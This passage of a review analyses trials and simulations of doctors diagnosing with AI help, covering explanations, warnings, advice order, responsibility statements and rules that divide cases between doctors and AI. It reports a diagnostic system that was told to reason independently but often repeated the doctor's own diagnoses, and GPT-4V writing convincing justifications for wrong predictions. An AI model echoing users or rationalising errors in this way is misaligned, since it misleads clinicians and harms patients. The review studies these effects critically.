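These percentages are consistent with 42 physicians using the tool and 40 working without it, in which case the number of correct answers rose from 28 to 42 in both groups. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the tool with the whole 11-point rise, although ordinary searching produced just as large a rise. Everett and colleagues had no such control for their second-opinion group, but their doctors had already searched before giving a first answer, so they had less to gain from looking again.

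The trial is much better evidence about speed than about accuracy. The physicians' three diagnoses included the right disease 49.2% of the time with the tool and 39.2% without it, a difference that could also be due to chance. The margin of error for this difference would be about 12 points even if every answer were independent, and the uncertainty is greater for other patients because the trial used only three cases.

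Prof. Valmed alone was right in only 33.3% of cases, the same as the physicians who used it and slightly below those who searched for themselves. Doctors therefore had little to gain on these three cases from following it more closely, although Yesil Science interprets the physicians' results as a failure to turn the tool's ability into better decisions. The 33.3% figure is also weak evidence of how good the tool is in general, since a tool that always solved one of the three cases and never the other two would get the same score.

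Among physicians with the tool, average confidence rose from 39% to 57% while accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so they were more overconfident at the end than at the start. The control group was also overconfident, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

Other rheumatology results are more favourable. Roemer and Schlicker report a benefit in a randomised trial with students, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*. The students may have benefited because, like the novices in reader studies, they started further behind the model.

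### Why doctors scored below the model

The difference in performance between assisted doctors and the AI alone varied widely. The last column of this table shows the share of the gap between unassisted doctors and the AI alone that assistance closed. The first row uses medians and the others use averages.

| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ordinary chatbot | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
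| Management, ordinary chatbot | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Diagnosis, AI as second opinion | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Diagnosis, AI as first opinion | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |

Taking the AI's score in the Everett trial as 90% lowers the last two shares to 47% and 67%. ALLIANCE is missing because doctors with ordinary resources already did as well as the tool. The large gap that made the 2024 trial famous is therefore an exception among these trials. It shrank considerably when different doctors solved the same vignettes with a different system.

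Goh and colleagues suggest that the model did better alone because its answers are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. They had refined their own prompt in advance and gave the model every vignette in full, whereas the doctors improvised. The Everett trial supports this explanation, because the doctors there had to paste in the whole case and the system already contained instructions for the model.

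If prompting is the problem, experience with chatbots should also help. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 changed scores by 5 points (−7 to 16) among physicians who already used it more than once a month and by −0.5 points (−8 to 7) among the others. This difference is in the expected direction, but the intervals are far too wide to confirm it. The management trial is harder to reconcile with the prompting explanation, because physicians with an ordinary chatbot and only basic instruction matched the model alone.

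What a doctor types can also make the model's advice less independent. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but it didn't always do so. The AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of 29 sampled second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of 29 matched cases in which the AI was not given the doctor's answers. The difference is large, although the sample covers just two vignettes. A doctor who tells a chatbot what she suspects may mistake a repetition of her own opinion for confirmation.

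**Which answers count as "AI alone".** No doctor in the 2024 trial saw the answers that scored 92%. For a fairer baseline, Everett and colleagues scored a random sample of the answers their system gave doctors in the first-opinion group. These answers scored 87%, close to the 85% scored by the doctors in that group. This suggests that much of the gap between the model alone and doctors using it in the 2024 trial came from differences in what the model was asked and what it replied, and less from doctors refusing good advice.

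However, the comparison between the two trials isn't randomised. In the later one, 39% of the doctors used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the earlier one, and all of them saw a demonstration. Everett and colleagues credit the design of their system for the difference in results because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. Those scores make a better model an unlikely explanation, but the doctors' greater experience with AI could still explain the difference. To isolate the effect of the design, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to the ordinary chatbot or the purpose-built one.

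Doctors may settle on a diagnosis early and then fail to change it. Sánchez points out that the 2024 trial didn't test this, and it couldn't have without recording first answers. Everett and colleagues did record them, in 146 second-opinion cases. In 61 of these, the doctor already had full marks for the final diagnosis and next steps. In the other 85, the score on that part improved in 52 (61%), so most doctors were willing to revise an answer they had already committed to.

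Some doctors may still have stuck too closely to their first ideas. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on this part of the form than those who saw it second (1.1 to 16). But this difference could also have arisen if the doctors' answers made the AI's second opinions less useful.

To measure how often doctors reject good advice, researchers need to know what the model told each doctor. Goh and colleagues saved the conversations and report that all 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the chatbot, but they don't report how often those physicians rejected a correct suggestion. In ALLIANCE, Knitza and colleagues found substantial over-reliance on the tool and little under-reliance. Physicians also followed planted errors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Neither result fits a general reluctance among doctors to take advice from language models, though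 they could still reject good advice in cases where they feel sure.

The scoring may explain part of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors who used it in the 2024 trial. The gap was 3 points out of 19, and 12 of the 19 points are for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis. A doctor with less than nine minutes per case may skip evidence she considers obvious, while the model fills in every box. The whole gap could then arise even if both named the same disease. Comparing them on the final diagnosis alone would test this. ALLIANCE did so and found no gap, but it used a different tool that performed much worse on its cases.

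### How newer models do on their own

The trials by Goh and Everett used GPT-4, and later models have done well against doctors on real patient records. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a 2026 study in *Science* by Peter Brodeur and colleagues. They gave the triage notes of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department to o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons in steps before answering. The model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two experienced doctors.

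Brodeur and colleagues also asked two doctors to tell which lists of diagnoses came from the AI and which from another doctor. One was right 15% of the time and the other 3%. The rates were presumably this low because the doctors could answer that they didn't know. Blinded graders in the trials may have had similar trouble recognising the model's answers, which would make their scores more trustworthy.

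Microsoft claims that its system is more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). AI performs less well on images. In RadLE 2.0, a radiology benchmark, radiologists still outperformed AI on a score that takes confidence into account.

These comparisons don't show how accurate doctors would be with the model's help. In the emergency study, the better doctor was right on about 42 of the 76 patients and the model on about 51. A doctor who always knew which answer to believe could get anywhere from 51 right, if the model was right on all of the doctor's 42, to all 76, if the two were right on mostly different patients. The separate scores don't show how much the correct answers overlapped, or whether a doctor could tell when the model was right. In the 2024 trial, using a model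 that scored 18 points above unassisted doctors raised doctors' scores by 2 points.

AI may also help radiologists who are more accurate than it is. In the spine X-ray data described earlier, doctors improved with an AI that was slightly less accurate than they were.

*RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system for rare diseases that combines the answers of several language models. At a patient's first visit, the system ranked the correct disease first in 65.5% of cases, compared with 57.1% for GPT-5. In a separate evaluation with 23 physicians and 1,287 cases, both the system alone and the physicians who used it outperformed unaided physicians. Chen and colleagues add that good collaboration takes more than showing doctors the model's output. This is consistent with the contrast between the ordinary chatbot and the purpose-built system in the earlier trials.

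## Trials of explanations, warnings and the order of advice

Researchers have tried to improve how doctors use AI by explaining its output, warning about it, hiding some of it, changing when it appears, or stating who is responsible for the diagnosis. A good intervention makes doctors less likely to follow wrong output without making them more likely to reject correct output.

A warning that lowers a doctor's trust in all of the AI's advice can also lower her accuracy. The hypothetical doctor described earlier scores 80 alone and 85 with AI. If a warning halves both the useful and the harmful corrections she adopts, wrong advice misleads her less often, but her score falls to 82.5. The warning would still look successful in a trial that tested her only on wrong advice.

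### Explanations of a skin diagnosis

An explanation should let a doctor check the AI's reasons. If the AI cites an irregular border that she can't see, she has grounds to reject its diagnosis. But a well-written explanation could also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested explanations on 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. All participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap of the image, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images.

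The lay people decided whether each of 12 skin lesions was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of them. The table shows how much the lay people's accuracy changed with AI.

| What lay people saw | AI right (points) | AI wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

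Written explanations made people follow the AI more without making them better at telling when it was right. This increased both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of incorrect advice by roughly half. Because the AI was usually right, written explanations produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. By these figures, they would do worse than the prediction alone only if the AI were wrong on more than about 42% of the lesions.

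The doctors had the harder task of looking at 12 images of various skin diseases and typing up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was wrong on an average of 2.5 of the images. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the doctors did best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points with a written explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better.

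Written explanations made the doctors' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could help doctors recognize which of their diagnoses are doubtful and decide when to consult a specialist.

### Why wrong advice didn't lower the doctors' accuracy

When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise. They think doctors check an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form an opinion. In support of this, 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors relied on the AI more. The lay people did a different task, so their results can't be compared directly with those of the doctors and students.

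However, the doctors had very little accuracy to lose on the images that the AI got wrong. They made about 380 assessments of these images. If they were right on 11.5% of them without AI, they had about 44 correct answers that the AI could lead them to change. Only half of the doctors answered before seeing the AI's output, so the study could observe such a change in only about 22 answers, divided among four kinds of output. The experienced physicians whom wrong output misled in the ear infection study had much more accuracy to lose.

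Accuracy also doesn't show whether a doctor followed the AI from one wrong answer to another. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease. The doctor first diagnoses ringworm, then switches to eczema because the AI suggests it. The AI has misled the doctor, but both answers score zero. Since most of the doctors' first answers were wrong, this could have happened often.

Xu and colleagues' measure of deference has a similar problem. They call a participant deferential if she was right only on images that the AI also got right. If the AI gets two images wrong, a doctor who ignores it and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of also getting both wrong. She would then count as deferential as long as she got any other image right. Less skilled people are therefore more likely to count as deferential even if they never follow the AI, which could explain part of the difference between students and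 doctors.

The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate without AI. Among lay people, the deferential participants scored 65.8% and the others 72.5%, a gap of 6.7 points. But the others had, by definition, at least one more correct final answer on the two images that the AI got wrong. One image in twelve equals 8.3 points, so the way Xu and colleagues sorted the participants could account for the whole gap.

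### Explanations that doctors can check

Other researchers have found that explanations made dermatologists more accurate. Their software, which they call *dermatologist-like explainable AI*, looks for the features dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. The version described in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two of these features, then lists the ones it found and outlines them on the image.

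In that study, 116 clinicians diagnosed lesions without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. The explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the software. But greater trust helps only if the software is right. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), six radiology experts trusted a wrong prediction more when it came with an explanation.

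Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, provide better evidence because they measured accuracy. Their 76 participants were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (*p* = 0.013). The improvement was unrelated to the dermatologists' experience. The study used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which doesn't separate cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

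The result may have been better because the explanation listed the features on which the diagnosis depended, so a dermatologist who saw that one was missing had a reason to doubt the diagnosis. GPT-4V instead wrote justifications for another model's predictions, even when they were wrong. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the two halves of the mole didn't match.

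Even an explanation that doctors can check may expose only some errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about AI that estimates how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation helped them check individual lesions, but not how the AI had combined them into a stage. In the respiratory failure experiment, heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray also did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions.

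*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, reports that radiologists were most accurate when a language model explained its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, even though doctors are used to such lists.

Some experiments can't show whether explanations make wrong advice more persuasive, because they include only correct advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* gave physicians eight chest X-rays and correct advice, with or without marks showing where the problem was. Physicians who weren't experts in the task benefited. The same marks on a wrong diagnosis might have helped them notice the error or made them more likely to accept it.

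### Warnings and confidence signals

With a warning about how much to trust the AI, the doctor doesn't have to judge that from the AI's reasoning. Qazi and colleagues, whose earlier trial found that trained physicians could still be misled by faulty advice, tested two kinds of warning together in 2026. They recruited 72 physicians trained in using AI and randomly assigned them to diagnose six vignettes with or without the warnings. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors.

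The first warning showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a coloured signal for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Qazi and colleagues, three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

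Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This score covers all six vignettes, so it doesn't show how the warnings affected responses to correct advice. If the warnings made no difference when the advice was correct, physicians gained about 15 points on the three vignettes with errors. But a gain of 20 points on those three and a loss of 5 on the others would produce almost the same overall difference.

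A gain of 15 points would be about half the estimated harm from planted errors in the earlier trial. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians.

The coloured signal also gave physicians new information about the patient, since it was in effect a second opinion from other AI systems. The improvement may come from that opinion as much as from greater caution. Researchers would have to test a general warning and the coloured signal in different groups to separate the two effects.

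The signal may also work less well on errors that AI makes by itself. The three models behind the signal may easily spot an error that researchers inserted into a good recommendation, but when ChatGPT makes its own mistake on a confusing case, they may make the same one and show green. One of the three was GPT-5.1, which had also produced the recommendations.

Some evidence suggests that accuracy figures alone affect trust. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that clinicians who saw figures on the AI's performance reported less trust than those who saw a standard clinical score. Clinicians who trust every recommendation a little less will reject more correct ones as well as more wrong ones.

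### Hiding the output that misleads

Another approach is to show AI output only where it is likely to help. Researchers developed such a strategy from an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans. The clinicians read every scan with and without AI, two weeks apart and in random order. Their accuracy was 87.2% without AI and 96.4% with it.

In the 8,000 assisted readings, clinicians corrected 833 wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's advice and abandoned 132 correct ones. They were unusually good at telling useful advice from harmful advice, following about 97% of the former and 24% of the latter. The 132 abandoned diagnoses still accounted for almost half of the errors in the assisted readings.

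The harm came mostly from the AI's less certain predictions. Clinicians were less accurate with the AI than without it when it put the chance of a tear between about 5% and 53%. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, predictions in the middle of the range also made radiologists less accurate.

To choose which AI predictions to hide, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the 8,000 readings. The model uses the AI's prediction, the clinician's type of training and the difficulty of the scan to estimate how likely the AI is to correct the clinician and how likely it is to mislead her. The strategy hides the prediction when the AI is more likely to mislead her than correct her. The researchers estimated that this would prevent 41.7% of the misleading cases, or about 55 of the 132, but would also lose some useful corrections.

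The researchers only simulated this strategy, by replacing assisted answers with the same clinician's unassisted answers wherever the model would have hidden the prediction. But a clinician who normally sees a prediction might guess from a missing one that the AI is unsure, and read the scan differently. The estimate is also probably optimistic because the researchers tested the strategy on the same readings they had used to design it. And they measured a scan's difficulty by how many of the 40 clinicians had got it wrong without AI, which a hospital can't know for a new patient.

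### Answering before seeing the AI

A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first may look mainly for findings that fit it. If she commits to her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, she has an independent opinion to compare with it, and a disagreement prompts her to look again. But if her diagnosis is wrong, she may still reject the AI's correct advice, either because she interprets later evidence as support for her own view or because she is reluctant to admit a mistake.

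Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to give their first answer before or after seeing the AI's advice. Everyone then gave a second answer, so both groups could reconsider. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy. For doctors, the difference was 2 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

More participants counted as deferential when the AI's advice came first. The share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which could be chance, and by 19 points among doctors given written explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls the doctors' deference in that situation particularly strong. But with 153 doctors divided among eight conditions, 19 points is about four people, and the measure of deference is unreliable.

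Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, found that doctors who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's agreed with it more than doctors who saw its output from the start. Their system, PULSE, combines a language model with a search of medical literature. The doctors diagnosed 82 difficult hormone disorders. Five junior specialists answered first (serial collaboration), while three other junior specialists and three residents had the system's output from the start (concurrent collaboration).

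| | Answered first | AI from the start: specialists | AI from the start: residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Main diagnosis right | 48–56% | 45–60% | 49–62% |
| Correlation with the AI's results | 0.72–0.88 | 0.29–0.60 | 0.39–0.75 |

The correlation measures how closely a doctor's right and wrong answers matched the AI's. The doctors who answered before seeing the AI's advice ended up with accuracy close to that of the AI alone, which was 57%, and none of them beat it. The best resident who saw the AI's advice from the start got 51 cases right, compared with the AI's 47. However, results among the doctors who saw it from the start varied more in both directions, and some did worse than any doctor who answered first.

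Huang and colleagues suggest that AI output shown from the start gives a doctor more possibilities to consider, while output shown at the end pulls her towards the AI's answer. She may also treat a late suggestion as a correction, particularly if she was unsure of her first answer. But the paper describes no random assignment, and different doctors saw the output at each stage, so differences between the doctors could explain the contrast.

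The doctors who answered first corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong answers after seeing the AI's. Some of the answers they left wrong were ones the AI had right, so they may still have been too attached to their first diagnosis. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who received the AI's opinion first also did better on diagnoses and next steps than those who received it second. Neither order has a clear advantage, and the best one may depend on whether doctors are more likely to accept bad advice or reject good advice.

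### Who is responsible for the diagnosis

Doctors may check the AI's advice less carefully if they feel that someone else shares the responsibility, but a doctor who bears all of it may reject good advice to protect herself. Liu and Wu tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, a randomised trial with results for 96 physicians in China, 24 in each of four groups.

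The physicians diagnosed ten vignettes based on questions from the national medical licensing exam. They first gave their own answer, then saw advice from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, and could revise their answer if it differed from the AI's. Three groups also read a statement about how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers, and saw reminders of it during the task. In the "dynamic" version, the reminders appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

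| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Difference from control (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement (control) | 59.2% | | |
| Full | 59.6% | +0.4 | −8.9 to +9.8 |
| Equal | 49.6% | −9.6 | −19.9 to +0.7 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | +12.5 | +4.3 to +20.7 |

The result for equal responsibility is consistent with physicians checking less carefully when they share the blame, but it could also be due to chance. The dynamic version produced a larger gain, though this may have come from the timing of the reminders. A prompt to look again at each disagreement might work just as well without mentioning responsibility.

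Liu and Wu also report that physicians in the dynamic group judged their own accuracy much better. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 in the control group and 0.38 in the equal-responsibility group. Liu and Wu define the gap as the difference between confidence in an answer and whether it was right. But 28% of answers were wrong, so an average of 0.04 would require physicians to have almost no confidence in their wrong answers. The figures probably compare average confidence with average accuracy instead, and a small gap is easier to achieve on that measure.

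The accuracy figures don't show which kind of error the dynamic version reduced. If GPT-5.2 was right on nearly all of these exam cases, the physicians improved mainly by accepting more correct advice. The same reminders could then do harm with a less accurate AI by making physicians more willing to follow its advice.

### Which errors the trials covered

Researchers have tested explanations most fully, comparing their effects when the AI's output was right and when it was wrong. For most of the other remedies, the main results combine these two cases or rely on a simulation.

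| Remedy | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanations, lay people | More harm | More benefit |
| Written explanations, primary care doctors | Little change, but little accuracy to lose | No clear advantage over the prediction alone |
| Marks on chest X-rays | Not tested | Non-experts benefited |
| Accuracy figure with coloured signals | Only a combined score, which improved | Only a combined score, which improved |
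| Hiding uncertain output | Fewer misled, in a simulation | Some corrections lost, in a simulation |
| Answering before seeing the AI | Possibly less deference, but results conflict | No clear evidence |
| Reminders of responsibility at disagreements | Only combined accuracy, which improved | Only combined accuracy, which improved |

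## Simulations that divide cases between doctor and AI

If doctors often misjudge when to follow AI, a hospital could make that decision for them by giving each case to whichever of the two is more likely to get it right. Researchers have mostly tested this idea by simulation. They take answers that doctors and an AI have already given on the same cases, apply a rule that picks one answer for each case, and calculate how accurate the chosen answers are. This requires no new work from doctors, so researchers can test many rules on one set of readings.

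### A rule with two thresholds

The simplest rules use the AI's confidence:

1. If the AI's probability of disease is below a lower threshold, such as 10%, call the patient healthy.
2. If it is above an upper threshold, such as 90%, call the patient ill.
3. Otherwise, use the doctor's unassisted answer.
4. Score the results against the reference standard, then repeat with other thresholds to find the most accurate pair.

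The table applies this rule to six invented patients.

| Patient | AI's probability | Doctor's answer | Answer under the rule | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | Ill | Healthy (AI) | Healthy |
| B | 8% | Healthy | Healthy (AI) | Healthy |
| C | 35% | Ill | Ill (doctor) | Ill |
| D | 60% | Healthy | Healthy (doctor) | Healthy |
| E | 70% | Healthy | Healthy (doctor) | Ill |
| F | 95% | Healthy | Ill (AI) | Ill |

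The doctor alone is right about three of the six patients, and the AI alone, with a cutoff of 50%, is right about four. The rule gets five right and sends only three to the doctor. Lowering the upper threshold to 65% would give Patient E to the AI and get all six right. Thresholds of 62% or 68% would do the same, but the three thresholds could perform differently on new patients. Researchers therefore need to test a rule on cases they didn't use to choose it.

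Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, used a rule of this kind to diagnose pneumonia. The AI diagnosed the X-rays for which its confidence was high, over half of the total, and a group of radiologists diagnosed the rest. The combination was more accurate than either the radiologists or the AI alone. Such rules can also reduce radiologists' workload. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

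### Counting the cost of errors and time

Agarwal and colleagues used their chest X-ray data to choose among three options for each case: the AI alone, the radiologist alone, and the radiologist with AI. For each level of the AI's prediction, Agarwal and colleagues picked the option with the lowest total cost:

total cost = *m* × expected loss from errors + cost of the radiologist's time

Here *m* is the dollar cost of missing a finding. A false alarm costs half as much, because the radiologists' own follow-up decisions implied that it was about half as bad. A radiologist costs $10 per patient, with or without AI, and the AI costs nothing.

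Suppose the AI gives the same prediction for 100 X-rays, and its errors on them do as much harm as 15 missed findings, while the radiologist's do as much as 10. Using the radiologist costs $1,000 and prevents harm equal to 5 missed findings, so she is worth using if preventing one missed finding is worth more than $200.

In the results for airspace opacity, the AI decides almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. Radiologists take more cases as that cost rises. But even when the cost is so high that their time hardly matters, they are involved in only 51% of cases, and they read most of those without AI. Compared with having radiologists read everything unassisted, this division reduces the loss from errors and saves $4.90 per patient.

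Assisted radiologists get few cases because either the AI alone or an unassisted radiologist is usually better. When the AI's prediction was below 20%, the AI alone was more accurate than radiologists who saw the prediction. When the prediction was in the middle of the range, unassisted radiologists were the most accurate.

This result comes directly from the recorded answers, so it doesn't depend on whether Agarwal and colleagues are right that radiologists underweight AI predictions and ignore the overlap with their own evidence. However, the choice of panel that set the reference standard affects the result. When other participants set the standard, the AI beat fewer than half of the radiologists, so a rule based on that standard would probably automate fewer cases.

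Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how best to divide cases if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own opinion. There would then be no reason to hide the prediction from them. If a missed finding cost $10,000, assisted radiologists would take 79% of cases, and the AI would decide the other 21%, where a radiologist would only confirm its answer. The argument for keeping radiologists and AI apart therefore depends on how radiologists use AI now, and better training could weaken it.

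### A rule that learns when to defer

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) introduces CoDoC, an earlier system that learns when to leave a case to a doctor. CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the doctor's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis for each past case, so a hospital can use it with commercial software that it can't modify.

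CoDoC deals with the problem of equally good thresholds by smoothing the data, so that each patient also counts as evidence about patients with similar scores. It then weighs the benefit and harm of deferring at each score. If the AI would call a patient ill, deferring helps when the patient is healthy and the doctor says so, and does harm when the patient is ill and the doctor misses it. The best rule is to defer when:

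(1 − *λ*) × *H* > *λ* × *D*

*H* is the share of all healthy patients who have that score and whom the doctor would clear. *D* is the share of all diseased patients who have that score and whom the doctor would miss. The weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. Smoothing improved the results when there were few cases to learn from but made almost no difference with large datasets.

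Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women in the UK's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Using this process only for the cases CoDoC deferred to it raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% at about the same sensitivity. That implies about a fifth fewer false alarms, although the figure in the abstract is 25%. The number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman.

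At a US hospital, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% while sensitivity stayed at 96.7%. The sensitivity figure is less certain because the test cases seem to have included only about 30 cancers.

The gains were less consistent for tuberculosis. Dvijotham and colleagues combined radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from Dhaka with the output of five commercial AI systems. CoDoC raised the specificity of three of them by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but it did not significantly improve the two best. To find out whether a better rule could have done so, the researchers chose CoDoC's rule using the test cases themselves. This gave it an unfair advantage, but it still hardly improved on the two AIs. The confidence scores of those two systems evidently gave very little indication of when a radiologist would do better.

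### Pooling independent answers

In another approach, a doctor and an AI each diagnose every case without seeing the other's answers, and a formula then combines their answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, did this with 2,133 vignettes from an online platform for medical professionals. Physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses, and five language models listed up to five diagnoses for each of the same vignettes.

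Software first matched different names for the same disease. A diagnosis then earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. Zöller and colleagues weighted these points according to how accurate the physicians or the particular model had been on other cases.

Suppose a patient has sarcoidosis. One doctor lists tuberculosis first, another lists lymphoma first, and a language model lists pneumonia first, but all three put sarcoidosis second. With equal weights, sarcoidosis gets 1.5 points and each of the other diagnoses gets 1, so the group's top diagnosis is correct even though none of the three listed it first.

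Combining one physician with one language model was more accurate than using either alone, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. Mixed groups also outperformed groups of only physicians or only models. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, but individual physicians had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to choose the same wrong disease than two models that were both wrong.

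The benefit would probably be smaller in practice. The platform's editors may choose cases for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues describe the gains they measured as an upper bound. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also old. Adding a physician helped the best model least, so newer models may gain less.

### Why independence helps

A doctor who sees the AI's answer may adopt its mistake, and then the doctor's and the AI's errors no longer cancel out. The doctor also has to decide how much weight to give the AI in each case, while a formula can set that weight from past results and apply it consistently. In the chest X-ray experiment, such a formula had a higher AUC than the AI alone, even though radiologists who saw the AI's predictions didn't improve on average.

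But independence isn't enough to achieve complementarity. When one doctor and one AI give yes-or-no answers, a formula with fixed weights resolves every disagreement in favor of the same one. If the hypothetical doctor scores 80 and the AI scores 90, the best such formula also scores 90. Doing better requires a third opinion, or probabilities or ranked lists that show how confident the doctor and the AI each are.

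Pooling also requires a doctor to read every case, so it can save time only where two doctors would normally read each one. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, the AI replaced one of two independent readers of eye photographs, with arbitration when the AI and the human disagreed. This substantially reduced human reading, and accuracy was comparable in some settings.

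### The argument for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the chest X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue in an editorial in *Radiology* that AI and radiologists should have separate responsibilities. They propose three models, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. In the first, AI prepares the patient's history before the radiologist reads the image. In the second, AI writes the report after the radiologist has read the image. In the third, called case allocation, AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two work together on the rest. Radiology Today quotes Rajpurkar as calling case allocation the most promising approach.

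The argument for dividing cases between doctors and AI is strong if doctors can't reliably tell when the AI is right. A rule for assigning cases, based on thousands of past ones, can use evidence that no individual doctor has. Dividing cases also keeps doctors from following wrong predictions, because they don't see them, and from overruling correct answers on the cases that the AI decides. Doctors can focus on the cases where they are more accurate than the AI.

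The simulations support only the allocation model. In the other two models, AI can still influence the radiologist, for example if its summary of the history omits that a patient with suspected pneumonia has no cough. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* identifies Rajpurkar as a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, so he may also have a commercial interest in how radiologists use AI.

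### What the simulations leave out

These simulations assume that doctors would read the remaining cases the same way they did when they read all of them. Suppose 5 of 1,000 women have breast cancer and the AI correctly clears 600 healthy ones. Among the 400 who remain, the share with cancer is 1.25%, up from 0.5%. Radiologists tend to find more cancers and raise more false alarms when cancer is more common, so their recorded answers may not predict how they would read this group. They may also guess that the AI was unsure about any case they receive. Agarwal and colleagues leave such reactions to future work, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the CoDoC study's setting as hypothetical.

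In one radiology benchmark, radiologists still outperformed AI on a score that took confidence into account. The AI's confidence may also be less reliable in a new hospital. Dvijotham and colleagues tested this with an AI on mammograms from a US population it hadn't trained on. The AI became less accurate, but after learning from local cases, CoDoC still outperformed both the AI and the radiologists. To do the same, a hospital would need confirmed diagnoses and unassisted readings for its own patients, and would have to notice when new scanners or software made the rule out of date.

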